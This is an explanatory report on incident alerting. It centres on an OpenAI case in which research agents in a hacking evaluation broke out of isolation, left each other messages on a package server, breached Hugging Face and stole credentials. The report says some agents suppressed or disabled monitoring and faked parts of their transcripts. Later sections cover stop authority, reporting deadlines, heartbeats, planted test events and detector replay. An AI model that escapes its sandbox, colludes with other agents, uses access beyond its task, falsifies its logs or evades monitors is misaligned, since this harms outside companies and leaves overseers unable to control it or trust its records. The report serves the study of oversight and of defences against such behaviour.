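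OpenAI was training several research models and testing their hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in software. Many of these agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some got around both limits and left each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages.

These were internal evaluations, and the agents ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers, such as filters for dangerous requests and a second model that reviews risky actions. In OpenAI's later experiments, restoring the customer version's software and instructions could cut the agents' tendency to compromise systems more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way, but it is better evidence of how people handle alerts. The dates below come from OpenAI's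 August 2026 technical report.

| Date | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no decision to stop |
| 27 June | A security tool detects an agent probing the internal network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows an outage of the package server | Responders find that agents have administrator control, shut the server down and rebuild it |
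| 7 July | None reported | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | None that staff act on | Agents breach Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual use of credentials | Responders begin stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had collected match those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |

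Detection worked in May, on 27 June and on 5 July. In June, the responders even realised that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network, but they misjudged the activity. The on-call staff may have let it continue because probing a network looks like part of an agent's job during a hacking test. The probing had gone outside the test, and they needed to check for that.

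Another failure was that apparently nobody was responsible for putting together the pieces of evidence that different groups had. One team saw the message board in May and the June responders saw it again, but OpenAI says its existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July alert.

The July response also addressed the security problem but not the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. The security team blocked the route the agents had used and removed the exposed credentials. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Just after midnight on 8 July, another attempt succeeded, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board. A reviewer who saw the earlier near misses might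 have questioned the restart.

Detection also had a serious gap. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the evaluations in question. On 17 July, OpenAI might still have found the connection by searching its network records for traffic to Hugging Face, but its inquiry was about its own data.

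On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. During that delay, at 14:43, agents stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### The rules OpenAI adopted

After the incident, OpenAI connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a notification system with these rules:

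- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. OpenAI describes this as a goal.
- The gravest alerts, such as one about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment.
- If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

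In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new pause rule, an alert of the most serious kind leads to a pause unless someone can explain it.

The two half-hours add up to an hour. If the rules had covered the 19 July alert, staff would have paused the runs by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents obtained the secrets. An hour can be fast enough to stop an attack that builds up over days, as this one did, but it is far too slow to stop a single destructive command like the one that erased PocketOS's database.

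The rules still depend on people. In August 2026, OpenAI was working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page, and on tools to stop all runs of a given type at once. It was also deciding who may stop a run, inform affected companies and approve a restart.

### The claim that the new monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later described replaying the recorded activity through the new monitors as a test. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and over 30 hours before the breach. The 30 minutes seem to start late on 9 July, but agents had already reached the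 internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained Hugging Face's credentials.

The replay is weaker evidence than those figures suggest. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting the same kinds of behaviour, so it tested them on a case it had tuned them to catch. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article, notes that the company did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. The published figures also omit how many false alerts the same settings would raise on ordinary runs. Nor can a replay show that staff would have stopped the agents after an alert, and in June they received one but did not stop them.

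A case from September is better evidence because it was a new event with a real response. During a training run, a model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its most advanced models while it improved their containment. This is only one case, however, and OpenAI chose to publish it.

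Diario TI also describes how the system decides what reaches a person. A reviewing model receives activity that probes flag as suspicious, plus a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag. An investigating agent can then examine the full history. In sensitive work, a final automatic check compares the transcript with network records.

By November, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says each model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access.

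Monitoring can itself be attacked. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, California's attorney general cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is another reason to page someone when a monitor goes silent.

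### What outsiders examined and what they criticised

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

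Their review focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned fixes, so METR did not check the account of who knew what in May, June and early July, which comes from OpenAI alone. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where its report says otherwise.

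Press accounts were harsher about the human response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week late because its monitoring was inadequate. She also points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. OpenAI's own report gives some basis for the criticisms about missed warnings and late detection, since it accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

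California goes further in its lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape and calling the breach one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

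*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This may give outsiders their first chance to check the monitoring claims.

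### Severity levels and a default action

An operator can turn the lessons of this incident into a written procedure. The procedure should state how serious each kind of alert is, how long staff have to assess it, and what happens if they don't respond. The levels below are for the two invented operations.

| Level | Delivery robots | Agent service | First response | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
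| Critical | Robot hits a person | Agent gets round an access control or alters a log | Automatic pause, then a page | The pause stays, and after 15 minutes it covers everything running the same software |
| Serious | Robot drives off its mapped streets | Agent uses a credential that its task did not supply | Page, with 30 minutes to show that the alert is false | The robot stops at the nearest safe place, or the session pauses |
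| Minor | Brakes weaker than commanded, but within the safe limit | Daily check finds no backup | Ticket for the next working day | The robot stays in the depot, or agents lose permission to delete |

The default action matters most at night. Suppose each person on call misses one page in ten, and the system tries three people in turn, waiting five minutes for each. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only one page in 1,000, but a public holiday or a phone network failure could make them all miss the same one. The system therefore has to be able to pause the work without them.

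Each alert also needs one named owner rather than a team, because everyone in a team may assume that a colleague has the alert. The owner keeps it until another named person accepts it. For a critical alert about an agent, the owner should bring in someone from security and someone who understands the model's behaviour; OpenAI needed both kinds of knowledge in July 2026.

Before closing an alert, the owner should search for earlier alerts about the same system. A rule that moves a second alert within 60 days up one level can enforce this. If OpenAI had logged the May observation as an alert, the June alert would have moved up a level because it came 32 days later. A 30-day window would have missed that connection but would still have linked the June alert to the one on 5 July.

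### Authority to stop

Anyone on call should be able to stop the work without asking permission, and should have the passwords and other technical means to do it. Managers should make clear that nobody will be punished for a stop made in good faith, even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

Restarting a run should be harder than stopping it. The person who approves a restart should not be responsible for finishing the run on time, because a deadline makes it more tempting to accept a harmless explanation for the alert. If the approver and the person responsible for the run disagree about whether to stop, the work stays paused while someone more senior decides.

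The procedure also has to define which sessions to pause. Pausing one of the 1,200 agents on the message board would have left the others working from the information it had already shared. If an agent's actions could have come from a faulty update or from messages between agents, the pause should cover every session that uses the same version or shared tools. If the cause is clearly limited to one customer's unusual request, pausing that session is enough.

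Operators can pause an agent by cutting its network access and withdrawing its credentials, which keeps its memory available for investigators. Terminating the agent may destroy evidence. If a task is dangerous to interrupt, such as moving customer records between two databases, the service should let the current step finish or reverse it. Stopping a robot in the middle of a road can also be dangerous, but the Cruise car shows that moving to the kerb can be worse.

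### Preserving evidence and resuming

Responders need to save evidence before they repair anything, because repairs often erase it, and someone needs to read that evidence before work resumes. OpenAI preserved the package server's storage before a rebuild that cleared the message board, and the copy presumably included the messages. But the evaluations resumed two days later, while the leaders in charge were still unaware of the board.

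For an agent, the evidence should include:

- the full traces of the affected sessions, and of others that used the same tools
- the exact model version, settings and permissions
- network records, and a list of every credential the agent used
- the alerts, and the responders' messages and decisions, with times

The traces should come from a recorder that the agent cannot alter. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had faked small parts by making a different command appear in place of the one they ran. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Responders can check a transcript by comparing it with network records from another machine. If an intrusion exposes the monitoring tool's credentials, responders should also discuss their plans somewhere the agents cannot read.

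Resuming should depend on conditions that the operator wrote before the incident. A reasonable set would be:

- The owner can explain what the system did and why, as well as how it was able to do it.
- Someone has tried to make the event happen again after the fix, and failed.
- Staff have seen an alert fire in a test of the same kind of event.
- A person with authority to restart has approved it in writing.
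- Work resumes on a small share of robots or sessions, and someone reviews the records daily for a week.

By OpenAI's account, its restart on 7 July would not have met the first condition. The company knew which weakness the agents had used, but its leaders did not know that the agents were cooperating.

If investigators cannot find the cause, the operator can resume operation with tighter limits, such as letting an agent read files but not delete them, or holding a robot to half speed. The operator should record that the cause is unknown, because the next event of the same kind will then deserve a higher level.

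### The cost of needless stops

A rule that pauses work whenever staff are unsure will cause some needless pauses. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a pause costs and how much harm it might prevent. If an alert has a probability *p* of being real, pausing is worthwhile on average when:

*p > cost of a needless pause ÷ (cost of a needless pause + harm prevented)*

Suppose interrupting or delaying one agent session costs $5. Pausing the whole service for 30 minutes interrupts about 210 open sessions and delays about 417 new ones, which costs around $3,100.

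| What pauses | Cost of a needless pause | Harm prevented | Pause if the chance that the alert is real exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% |
| Whole service | $3,100 | $5,000 | 38% |
| Whole service | $3,100 | $1 million | 0.3% |

An alert from the service's first detector justifies pausing a single session, even though only 0.9% of its alerts are real. A second check raises the precision to 30%, which is enough to justify pausing the whole service for an attack that could reach many customers, but not for one customer's deleted files. Both conclusions assume that the pause comes in time to prevent the harm. If it would prevent only half the harm, the alert must be roughly twice as likely to be real to justify the pause.

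Needless stops also affect how people behave. If each of the four daily false alerts paused the whole service for half an hour, they would disrupt about 2,500 sessions a day, an eighth of the total. Customers would leave, and engineers would soon look for reasons to exempt their own work. An operator should therefore count its needless stops and try to make each one less disruptive before it tries to stop less often. A long run with no needless stops may be a bad sign, because it suggests staff are waiting until they are certain before they act.

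OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face incident were much larger. The company stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It says the work on safeguards came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. Stopping one evaluation on 27 June would almost certainly have caused less expense and delay.

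### Reporting deadlines

Some events also start a legal deadline for reporting to an authority. The rules differ mainly in how long the company has to report and what it must know before that time starts to run.

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies that the agency has named to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The current version, the Third Amended Standing General Order, took effect on 16 June 2025. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA keeps the requirements unchanged and seeks approval to collect the reports for another three years. The agency also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

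Companies have five days to report a crash to NHTSA if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the vehicle hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing after the crash. Companies report some less serious crashes involving automated driving monthly. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, so each operator has to learn from those by itself.

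Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but it has little practical effect until the postponed high-risk duties begin, in December 2027 at the earliest. A provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes, which is another reason to save evidence before repairing anything.

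California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable AI models. Its narrow definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A breach that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would not automatically qualify.

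New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, that period began when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts that supported a reasonable belief in one. The governor's December 2025 announcement described it as beginning when the developer determines that an incident occurred. The later starting point could give a company weeks to investigate before the 72 hours begin, so it is prudent to plan for the earlier one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

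| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's General Order, specified serious crashes | 5 days | The company receives notice of the crash, verified or not |
| NHTSA's General Order, other reportable crashes | 15th of the following month | The company receives notice |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident, but it must report at once when it establishes a likely link to its system |
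| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident, or discovers the imminent risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident or determines that it occurred, depending on the version |

The company that runs the agent service rents its model, so the California and New York rules would apply to the model's developer instead. The developer may depend on the service's logs to discover an incident, so their contract should set a deadline for the company to report one, perhaps 24 hours.

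### How a monthly review delays the clock

When a reporting deadline is counted from the day a company discovers an event, a company that reads its logs less often has more time to report. Suppose a driverless car brushes a cyclist on 2 March. The cyclist rides away and nobody complains, but the car sends a record of the contact to the company's server. A reviewer reads it in the monthly review on 31 March. If the five-day deadline for reporting to NHTSA starts then, the report is due on 5 April, 34 days after the crash.

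The company may already be late. NHTSA defines notice as information from any internal or external source, in any form, including vehicle reports. On a strict reading, the company had notice when the record reached its server on 2 March, so the report was due on 7 March and is 24 days overdue by the time of the review. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that timeliness depends on when the manufacturer becomes aware of the crash, which leaves some room for the later date, but a company would be unwise to rely on it.

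The same delay affects AI developers. With a 30-day review interval, an incident waits 15 days on average before someone reads about it. If the developer then takes the full 15 days California allows for reporting, the state would learn of the incident after 30 days on average and 45 days at worst. Daily review would cut the worst case to 16 days.

Deadlines that run from when a company learns of an incident also make careful companies look worse. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes than one that learns of them mainly from its customers. A regulator could reduce this unfairness by running the deadline from when a company should reasonably have known of the incident.

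An operator can avoid the problem by giving every event with a legal deadline its own trigger and a same-day ticket. It should also log when each record arrived, when a person first opened it, and when someone decided what it meant. The operator can then show when the reporting period began and spot a record that sat unread for a month.

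## Testing whether logging, review and alerting work

Timestamps can show that a record sat unread, but not that a record never arrived. The agent service's dashboard would show a week without violations if the agents behaved well, but also if the detector couldn't recognize their violations or if their records stopped reaching the detector.

With the second check in place, the agent service should get about 12 true alerts a week, so a week with none is almost certainly due to a fault rather than good behaviour. This reasoning doesn't work for rare harms, because a robot fleet that injures one person a year will have many months without an injury alert whether or not its logs work.

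An operator can learn more by using heartbeats, comparing the number of actions with the number of records, and planting events. A planted event is a staged safety event that the operator follows from the trigger to the human response.

| Heartbeat | Records compared with actions | Planted event | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Too few | No alert | The log or its connection has failed |
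| Arrives | Too few | Alert in some parts of the system only | Part of the log is missing |
| Arrives | Equal | No alert | The detector is blind to this event, or the alert went astray |
| Arrives | Equal | Alert, but nobody acts | The staff or the procedure failed |
| Arrives | Equal | Alert and correct response | Few real events of the kinds tested |

### Microsoft's lost security logs

Starting late on 2 September 2024, some of the programs that collect logs on Microsoft's cloud servers stopped uploading them. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month* quotes Microsoft's explanation that a fix for another problem had introduced a bug. If a collector received rapid instructions to change its upload address while sending data, its upload process gradually locked up. The rest of the collector still worked, so it kept saving logs to a local store of limited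 size. When that store was full, new entries overwrote the oldest ones, which Microsoft could not recover.

Microsoft detected the fault on 5 September, two to three days after it began. Customers' services kept running, so no outage drew attention to it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that the workaround, restarting the collectors periodically, came two weeks later and was only partly effective.

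Microsoft's notice to customers gave the period as 2 to 19 September, but some services' logs had gaps for longer. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) lists sign-in logs as incomplete from 5 September to 3 October. Logs from Azure Virtual Desktop, a remote desktop service, were incomplete from 14 September, nine days after Microsoft found the fault.

Some of the customers' own alerts depended on the missing data and may have failed too. Business Insider, which first reported the loss, said there was no evidence of attacks resulting from the gap. This is limited reassurance, because the missing sign-in records might have contained evidence of an intrusion.

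One affected service, which developers use to sign software, underbilled customers because signature records were missing. Comparing signatures with records each day could have exposed the loss. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* reports that Microsoft later planned to monitor the health of its logging platform and close gaps in its end-to-end testing.

A longer failure followed from 17 February to 17 November 2025, when a code fault kept some sign-in events from reaching Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft product that looks for suspicious activity. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) argues that either nobody monitored the connection properly or nobody acted on the results. Another Microsoft system still had the events, so regularly comparing the two systems could have revealed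 the gap.

### Heartbeats that test the whole path

A heartbeat has to travel by the same route as the data it monitors. In September 2024, only the uploads from Microsoft's collectors had failed, so a separate "still running" message might have kept arriving.

The same idea can test the alerting system. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts*, a lesson from a training company, sets it up in this way:

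1. Write an alert rule that is always true.
2. Send the resulting alert every few minutes to a service outside the organisation's own network.
3. Have that service notify staff if an expected alert does not arrive.

Allawala's *Monitoring reliably at scale* describes Airbnb's version of this method. The company found that its monitoring depended on the shared infrastructure it was supposed to monitor, so one failure could disable both. It moved the monitoring to separate machines and added a second system to monitor it. The second system sends a constant alert to an outside cloud service, which pages the person on call if the alert stops arriving.

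The size of the local store limits how long an operator has to notice a missing heartbeat:

*time until records are lost = storage space ÷ logging rate*

The agent service produces 20 GB of traces a day. If uploads stop and its gateway can hold 5 GB, the gateway starts losing records after six hours. If staff take three days to notice, they can recover the last six hours of traces but have lost the other 66 hours.

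A heartbeat alert is useful only if someone or something notices when it stops. *Always Firing Alerts*, from the documentation of the database company Yellowbrick, describes a constant alert that goes to a "null receiver" to avoid noise, so it sends no notifications. If the alert stops, nobody will know unless the operator has added an outside service to monitor it or someone happens to be looking at the screen.

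A heartbeat also tests only one alert rule, so it continues even if an update deletes all the others. *prometheus self-monitoring*, part of the Tor Project's planning for its own monitoring, considers a server that is running with an empty configuration. It cites a suggestion to feed in a test measurement and check that an alert goes out.

### Comparing actions with records

The share of activity that a log covers is:

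*coverage = actions with a record ÷ all actions*

The number of actions must come from a source other than the log. The agent service can get a count from each tool of the commands it received, and the robot company can compare the distance on each robot's wheel counter with the distance in its log. If the tools received 1,000,000 commands in a day and the log contains 985,000 of them, coverage is 98.5%.

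All 15,000 missing records could come from the one tool that can delete customer data, so the service should compare the counts separately for each tool, software version and hour. It should also count unique record numbers, because 15,000 duplicates would hide 15,000 losses. Numbering the calls in a session reveals a gap in the middle but not a missing final call, so the agent software should also report the total number of calls when the session ends.

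Coverage can be low even when nothing has broken. According to a guide from the security training organisation SANS, *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), one commonly used table of Microsoft 365 activity contains roughly 40% of the full audit log by default, and nothing in the data shows that the rest is missing. A detector with 90% recall that reads only this table would catch about 36% of all violations, assuming they are spread evenly across the full log.

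### Planted events

For the robots, a planted event might be a padded dummy that rolls into a robot's path, or a laser scanner that a technician unplugs. For the agent service, it might be a scripted session on a test account in which an agent tries to delete a decoy database. The tester notes when the event happened and then looks for it at each later stage. Suppose the service plants 100 events over three months:

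| Stage | Events remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | – |
| Recorded in the log | 98 | 2 |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 8 |
| Alert reaches a person | 89 | 1 |
| Person opens it within the time limit | 80 | 9 |
| Person takes the right action | 68 | 12 |

Testing the detector alone would have shown a recall of about 92% (90 of the 98 recorded events). The whole chain caught 68%, and most of the losses came after the alert had reached a person, so a better detector would not prevent them.

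Small tests give weak evidence. If the chain catches all of 20 planted events, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 events without a miss.

Staff should know that tests happen, but not which alerts are tests. One person keeps the list of tests and steps in before anyone calls an ambulance or pauses a paying customer's work. Everyone else should treat each alert as real, because people can easily ignore a genuine alert if they assume it's probably a test. OpenAI's on-call staff may have made a similar mistake in June 2026, when agents in a hacking test probed the internal network.

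Planting events also affects the recall being measured. Adding 20 a day to the first detector's 202 alerts raises the share of alerts worth finding from about 1% to 10%, and the luggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues suggests that reviewers miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Measured recall would therefore be higher than in a week without planted events, but the improvement may last if the service keeps planting them every day. Airports do something similar when they add false images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

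The planted events should be hard enough to make the test informative. People who didn't build the detector should write the events, basing them on incidents at other companies, and should run some at night and at weekends. They must also remove them from the near-miss chart, the precision figure and any report to a regulator.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Planted events measure recall only for harms that someone thought of. To estimate how many real events went unnoticed, an operator can search for them with two independent methods and check how many events both found. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

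Suppose the agent service's detector and reviewers find 40 serious violations in a month. Customer complaints reveal 30, and 20 violations are on both lists. The detector and reviewers found 20 of the 30 that customers reported, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all violations, the total is:

*40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60*

The two lists contain 50 different violations (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are on neither list. Because the counts are small, chance alone could put the true total between about 50 and 70.

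The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a violation neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is often wrong because some violations are hard for either method to catch. For example, both the detector and the customer may miss a customer list sent to the wrong recipient. If the month included 20 more violations that both missed, the two lists and the estimate of 60 would stay the same, but the true total would be 80, with 30 violations missed instead of 10.

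Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, so an operator should treat it as a minimum. Showing the second reviewer what the first has flagged also lowers the estimate, because it increases the overlap. The estimate will be too high if the methods tend to find different kinds of events. If the detector mostly finds deletions and customers mostly notice wrong bookings, the overlap might be only 5, and the estimate would rise to 240. Failing to match two reports of the same event also makes the estimate too high.

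A monitor and customer complaints are therefore a better pair than two language-model monitors. Reading random sessions is better still, because the detector does not affect which sessions are chosen. For rare events, however, planted events are more practical, because random reading is slow. At one violation in 10,000 sessions, finding ten would take about 8,300 hours of reading.

### Replaying new detectors on old logs

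An operator can test a new detector by running it on old logs and seeing when it would have raised an alert. The replay should feed in the records in the order they arrived, including any delays, so that the detector cannot use information that was not yet available. A replay is quick, doesn't disturb anyone, and lets the operator compare several settings on the same data.

It is tempting to replay a known incident, see an alert, and conclude that the new detector works. But even a useless detector could pass that test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a detector knew nothing about attacks and flagged 1% of transcripts at random, the chance that it flagged at least one of those agents would be:

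*1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ = 99.9%*

The replay therefore also has to include ordinary records. Suppose two detectors catch an old incident on its first day. On 20,000 ordinary sessions, one raises 2 false alerts and the other raises 2,000. Only the first would be usable, but a report that covered only the incident would not show the difference.

OpenAI's evidence for its automatic review system has this weakness, and so does its claim that newer monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face incident earlier. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that the system would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions in a set of runs from the incident. To judge that claim, readers would need to know how many dangerous actions the runs contained and how many flags the system raises on ordinary runs with the same settings.

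Even if a detector raises few false alerts, catching one incident is weak evidence that it will catch the next. At 95% confidence, one catch in one trial is consistent with a detection rate as low as one in 20. Engineers should tune the detector on some incidents and test it on others set aside beforehand.

Replaying only ordinary records has the opposite weakness, because it can't show whether an alert would catch a real event. Airbnb's *It Wasn’t a Culture Problem* describes a tool that simulates proposed alerts on past data before engineers deploy them. Airbnb manages about 300,000 alerts, and says the project reduced alert noise by 90% and cut a month of adjustments to an afternoon. In its example, an alert fires once a day over a simulated week. The engineer raises the threshold, the alert stops firing, and the change is ready for release.

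That decision is right if all of those alerts were harmless. But an alert that could never fire would give the same result, so the engineer also needs to replay a few real failures and check that they still trigger the alert at the new threshold.

Old logs contain only what the old triggers saved, and standard charting tools may show averages that hide short peaks, a problem Airbnb had to solve. Replaying the logs also cannot test whether staff would have acted.

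### Measures and how people game them

An operator can track the whole chain with seven measures.

| Measure | Formula | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on planted events | Planted events that raised an alert or that review found ÷ events planted | Plant only easy events, or warn the staff |
| Precision | Alerts about real events ÷ all alerts | Raise the threshold until only obvious events remain |
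| Time from event to alert | Time of alert − time of event | Start the clock when the record arrives |
| Time from alert to action | Time the machine stopped or the agent lost access − time of alert | Count a click on "acknowledge" as the action |
| Reviews done on time | Reviews finished by the due date ÷ reviews due | Sign off records unread, or cancel late reviews |
| Alerts that led to action | Alerts after which someone changed something ÷ all alerts | Count a needless restart as an action |
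| Activity covered | Actions with a record ÷ all actions, from an independent count | Leave new tools out of both counts |

Some of these measures show problems that others don't. A team that raises its alert threshold to improve precision will usually lose recall, so managers should see both numbers. A reviewer who signs off on records without reading them will have a perfect on-time score but will miss any planted records among them.

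Precision and the share of alerts that led to action can differ widely. An alert may report a real event that needed no response, as with most of the fast heart rhythms in the hospital study by Drew and colleagues. Staff may also act on a false alert, and sometimes should, since pausing one agent session causes little disruption. If the operator did not count pauses that turned out to be unnecessary as actions, a target for the share of alerts that led to action would discourage staff from pausing sessions as a precaution.

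Average alert times are misleading when they leave out events that never raised an alert. Suppose seven of ten planted events raise an alert after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 minutes, and the other three never do. The median of the seven is 4 minutes. Including the three missed events, counted as slower than the other seven, raises the median to 5.5 minutes and shows that 30% of events got no alert. Planted events are especially useful for timing because the tester knows exactly when each one began.

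### How much operators disclose

Recent disclosures vary in how much outsiders can learn from them. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) is short but useful. The security company reports that a background task failed at 15:00 UTC on 24 January, that engineers resolved the problem at 23:30 UTC on 26 January, and that the failure affected only some detections. Customers can use these times to identify the 56.5 hours they need to check again.

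Microsoft disclosed the 2025 sign-in gap on 16 March 2026, three and a half months after it deployed the fix, and told customers they did not need to act. Office 365 for IT Pros disagrees, because a customer who investigated a suspected intrusion during those nine months may have drawn the wrong conclusion. The delay also mattered because customers delete old logs. When the notice appeared, a customer who kept the original sign-in records for 180 days could check only the last two of the nine months.

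A disclosure can also fail to reach the people who need it. Microsoft announced its 2024 log loss in an administration portal that many security teams could not open, according to Techzine's *Microsoft bug crippled security logs*. Microsoft said it had told all affected customers, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not been told.

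*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that OpenAI's long technical report on the Hugging Face incident includes almost none of the reasoning of the models or of OpenAI's employees, whereas METR's report quotes the models. For anyone studying alerts, the missing employee reasoning matters more, because it would help explain why staff let the June run continue.

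These companies were all explaining failures. Outsiders would learn more if companies published figures regularly, whether or not something had gone wrong. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode is a good example of candour about a detector, but it does not measure whether people respond to alerts in time.

### A checklist for an outside auditor

The auditor should choose the dates and sessions to examine, and ask for at least one planted event that the operator has not seen before, preferably outside office hours.

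| What to request | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| The list of safety events and triggers, with every change to it | Nobody has changed it since launch, although the tools or streets have changed |
| The heartbeat's settings, and proof that someone received an alert when it stopped | The heartbeat goes to nobody, or runs on the system it is meant to check |
| Counts of actions and records for a day the auditor picks | Both counts come from the same log |
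| Results of all planted events, including failures, with times at each stage | 100% recall on events that the detector's designers wrote |
| The review log, including reviews that found nothing | Records only of reviews that found a problem |
| Muted and deleted alerts, with reasons and end dates | Mutes with no end date |
| Replay results for known incidents and for ordinary records | "It would have caught the last incident", with no count of false alerts |
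| Every known gap in the logs, with dates for its start, detection, repair and disclosure | "We have never had one" |
| The alerts, messages and decisions from one serious event | A summary written afterwards, with no original records |
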